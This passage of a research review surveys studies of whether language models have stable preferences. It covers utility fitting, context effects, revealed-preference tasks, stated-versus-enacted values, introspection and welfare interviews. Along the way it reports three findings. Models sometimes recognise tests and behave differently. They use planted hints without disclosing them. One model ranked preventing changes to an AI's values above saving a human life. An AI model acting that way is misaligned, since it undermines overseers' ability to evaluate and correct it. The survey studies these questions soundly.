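Other researchers have looked for preferences that cover much more than one task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to say which they would prefer. Each outcome x then received an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the formula

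chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time.

If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems, which become more coherent as models grow.

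They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These rates are much more fragile than the rankings. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

utility = a × ln(N) + b.

If the two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. Halving the gap reduces an exchange rate of 10 to about 3 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

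The wording of the question adds to the doubt because it asks which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer, without specifying that choosing one prevents the other. A model could treat this as a choice between two pieces of good news, and its answers would then show little about whose lives it would save if it had to choose.

### The same choice in a different task

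In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether these preferences persist when the task changes. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the same questions either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They did not tell the models to play a different character in any of the tasks.

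The broad ranking of 50 outcomes like those in the earlier study hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts, where 1 would mean an identical order. But on average 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did this for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

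Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratios between the utilities of pairs of outcomes across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure compares the two most extreme contexts, while the typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Ratios become unstable when one outcome has a utility close to zero, which probably explains some of the very large shifts the study reports.

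Rewording the questions had much less effect than changing the task. In a separate test where models compared countries on qualities such as beauty or democracy, changing the task significantly altered one Llama model's choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing how randomly the model picks its words. Earlier studies had mostly tested small changes like the last two, which may explain why preferences looked more stable in them. Asking the question on its own didn't give a neutral result either. Across the five models, the answers it produced favoured richer countries more than the average answers over all the contexts did.

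These results don't show that the model itself wants different things in different tasks. A human ghostwriter would also choose different examples for a school essay and a Reddit post, because they have different readers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. Alice has the same problem, except that hers involves beliefs about Bob's cards rather than beliefs about the user.

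*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach. When a model has to answer with a single letter, it scores each available letter and picks one by exactly the Boltzmann rule, which economists have to assume people follow.

But such scores exist whatever the model is doing, just as the logarithm of an action's probability always works as a reward. They are useful as utilities only if they depend on what the letters stand for. Before estimating anything, the study therefore applies six checks, including whether preferences are transitive. It finds that the models were coherent about the economic content of their options, but that economically irrelevant features also affected their choices.

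### Making models do what they choose

Most of these experiments use imaginary outcomes, so the model's answer has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In the first experiment, each model chose whether to do a task n times or 2n times. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. With the length of the output held constant, models usually chose fewer repetitions more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was generally larger in more capable models.

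In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues rated the questions on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a gap of d points means that a model should choose the favourite with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The most popular type of question was usually rated more than 600 points above the least popular, and a 600-point gap means a model would choose the more popular type 97 per cent of the time. Questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome were rated 310 points lower, so a model would choose an otherwise identical question about 86 per cent of the time.

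The researchers let the models write whatever they liked, which produced 400 essays, 84 per cent of them contemplative. They then used a model to write questions that would lead to similar texts, which they called leisure questions. Nearly every model preferred leisure questions to the types of question that people had asked on Quora.

This may reflect a preference for abstract reflection or for better writing. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. A fairer test would have a model rewrite the human questions first. The tedium result doesn't have this problem, because both options in each pair contained the same kind of task.

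Wang and colleagues argue that the choices in their experiment reveal more than answers to hypothetical questions because the choices have consequences for the model. A real prize works in experiments with people because we already know that people want money. Having to convert 80 numbers is a penalty for a model only if it minds doing so, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. The design does establish that the choices control what the model does next.

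The models also tended strongly to choose by position, some favouring the first option and others the second, whatever it was. The researchers varied the order at random, so they could estimate this habit and remove it from their ratings, but they didn't remove it when they measured how often preferences formed cycles. More capable models had fewer cycles, both for the questions and for a third set of choices between professional tasks. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position habits, the trend for questions weakened somewhat, and the trend for professional tasks was no longer statistically significant. Part of what looks like growing coherence may therefore be a decline in choosing by position.

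We might expect a model to work harder for an outcome it really wants. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test of this with seven models. The researchers first estimated each model's utilities, then had it write essays, grant proposals, accident reports or translations. The consequences at stake were sometimes good and sometimes bad by the model's own ranking. Other models judged the writing without being told which kind was at stake, and their judgments showed no reliable difference in quality.

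The models had room to improve, since other cues in the prompt changed the quality of their work. This counts against the explanation that they were already doing their best whatever the reward. The result suggests that a ranking fitted to a model's choices can describe those choices well and still have little influence on anything else the model does.

Another weakness of records of past behaviour is that models sometimes recognise tests and act differently in them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that this had so far had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5. Wang and colleagues think their own results are fairly safe from this problem, because a model that recognised the test would still have to guess whether the researchers wanted it to prefer metaphors to Roman numerals.

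### Comparing words with choices

Several studies compare the principles a model states with the choices it makes in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compared answers to general questions of principle with choices in detailed scenarios, such as a runaway trolley that the model could divert. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were still hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of stated preference. The same objection applies to most such studies, although a gap between principles and choices in particular cases is still worth knowing about.

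How closely a model's stated values match its decisions depends heavily on whether it may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then to decide 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its stated ranking and the ranking implied by its decisions was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

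Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the ranking, which removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. Forced answers had made the model seem to contradict itself, often when it had no clear preference. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Some models then gave so many neutral answers that few decisions remained, so the low correlation may only reflect a lack of data.

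The researchers also gave each model its own stated ranking before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably make its decisions match the ranking, and the Claude models followed their rankings less closely than they had without the reminder.

### Can a model report what is inside it?

The evidence that models describe themselves badly comes mostly from cases where nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which the right answer was known. Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices by giving particular weights to different features of the options, then asked the models what weights they used. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for the larger model and 0.50 for the smaller. The reports accounted for at most a little over a quarter of the variation in the actual weights, which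 is far from complete but much better than guessing.

Unlike Armstrong's proposed lie detector, this test has an independent record of the right answers, because the researchers gave the models these preferences. They could also make the reports more accurate by training the models on correct examples. But training can presumably make a model's reports less accurate too.

A model could report its internal state correctly without looking inside itself, by guessing from general knowledge or from what it has already written. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that changing the state would change the report. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also have some internal representation of being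 in that state, rather than turning the state directly into words.

Researchers can test the second criterion by changing the model's internal state. In concept injection, they find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, add it while the model is working, and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which surveys this work, describes a model that reported an "overly intense, high-volume" concept after researchers added the pattern for text in capital letters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such experiments that models can sometimes report their internal states correctly, but warns that the procedure puts them in an unnatural situation.

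*Latent Introspection* (2026) rules out the possibility that the model is reading its own output. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. They had fixed the text of that first part beforehand, so the transcript was the same with or without the injection. Yet under some prompts, the model's answers carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The study claims only that this information persists inside the model and affects its answers, not that the model has a special ability to monitor itself.

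Other evidence is less favourable. In one experiment described in the survey, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. When researchers planted hints about the answer to a question, models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning, much like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed. The favourable results mostly concern injected concepts, which a model could notice without knowing what it wants.

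### Interviews with models

Developers have begun to ask models about their preferences before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports interviews about the model's circumstances, choices between tasks, and trade-offs between helpfulness and measures that would benefit the model. The model expressed a mildly positive view of its situation and rated its feelings very consistently across interviews. Its most frequent concern was that its reports might not be valid, because its positive answers might result only from its training.

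Consistent answers do little to address that concern. If training has made content and discontented models equally likely to say they are content, a hundred positive answers are no more informative than Alice's claim to want money when she would make it whatever she wanted. Training could also have produced the model's doubts about its reports, so those doubts don't settle the matter either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions about its welfare as if trained in how to answer them.

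What a model has read can also change its answers. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz discusses that model's estimate of the chance that its interests matter morally, which fell from 41 per cent to between 15 and 35 per cent after Anthropic gave the model a draft of its system card and other internal documents. An estimate should change in response to relevant evidence, so the fall isn't a sign of dishonesty. But Mowshowitz calls the choice of documents "stacking the deck", and other documents might have raised the estimate.

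Interviews are more useful alongside evidence that doesn't depend on the model's words. *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test using pairs drawn from 3,600 invented tasks. The best predictors of the model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. According to *Section 5* of the same notes, the model's expressed preferences also correlated with internal patterns that represent emotions. Anthropic included assessments by a clinical psychiatrist and by Eleos AI Research, an outside research group. Agreement between these sources would be strongest as evidence if training had affected only one of them, but the same training can shape a model's answers, choices and internal patterns.

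Newer models have not changed the general picture. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the model Anthropic released in November.

### Whether there is a stable preference to find

Mazeika and colleagues think that models have real value systems, and Wang and colleagues describe models' preferences as strong, consistent and stable. They can cite as evidence that the preferences contain few cycles, that models from different companies rank options similarly, and that training doesn't obviously explain some of the preferences. For example, more capable models tend to avoid tedious work more, even though developers have good reason to want models that will do it. Coming from training wouldn't make a preference less real, since people also get many of their preferences from their upbringing.

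Trhlik and colleagues reply that a model has a different set of preferences for each context. Mahajan and colleagues argue that many preferences are indeterminate, and that forced choices hide this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which covers 106 models, supports parts of both views. It finds that advanced models have a settled core of values, but that their answers to the same question can swing between opposing positions. It therefore treats a model's values as a distribution of answers rather than a single answer.

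The evidence on capability also seems to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more consistent, while in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most between contexts and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed least. Both findings can be true, because a capable model may rank outcomes very consistently within each context but in a somewhat different order when writing a news article than when writing a Reddit post. A weaker model may also choose more erratically in every context, which would make any real shifts harder to detect.

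People's priorities also change between work and home, but we don't usually conclude that they have none. Neither group ran its experiments on people, so we don't know whether a person's exchange rates would shift by less than a factor of 2.47 across the same five tasks.

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as wanting something. We would expect few preference cycles and a good fit to a utility function from an agent with its own preferences, but also from a program that has learned to predict how a certain kind of person would answer. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and this worked better in larger models. This shows that the model contains information about the ranking, but a program that only imitated someone would need that information too.

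Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanation, that the agent wants nothing and acts from habit, is harder to dismiss for language models because we don't know them as well as we know people. The finding that models don't work harder for outcomes they rank highly is roughly what we would expect if the explanation were true. Their aversion to tedious work fits it less well, though a habit of choosing shorter lists of conversions would produce the same behaviour.

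For some purposes, an observer doesn't need to know what a model wants. A hospital could test a model on patients whose diagnoses are already known, using the exact prompt the hospital plans to use, and count how many cases the model misses. If the hospital later adds a probability to the prompt, it should run the test again.
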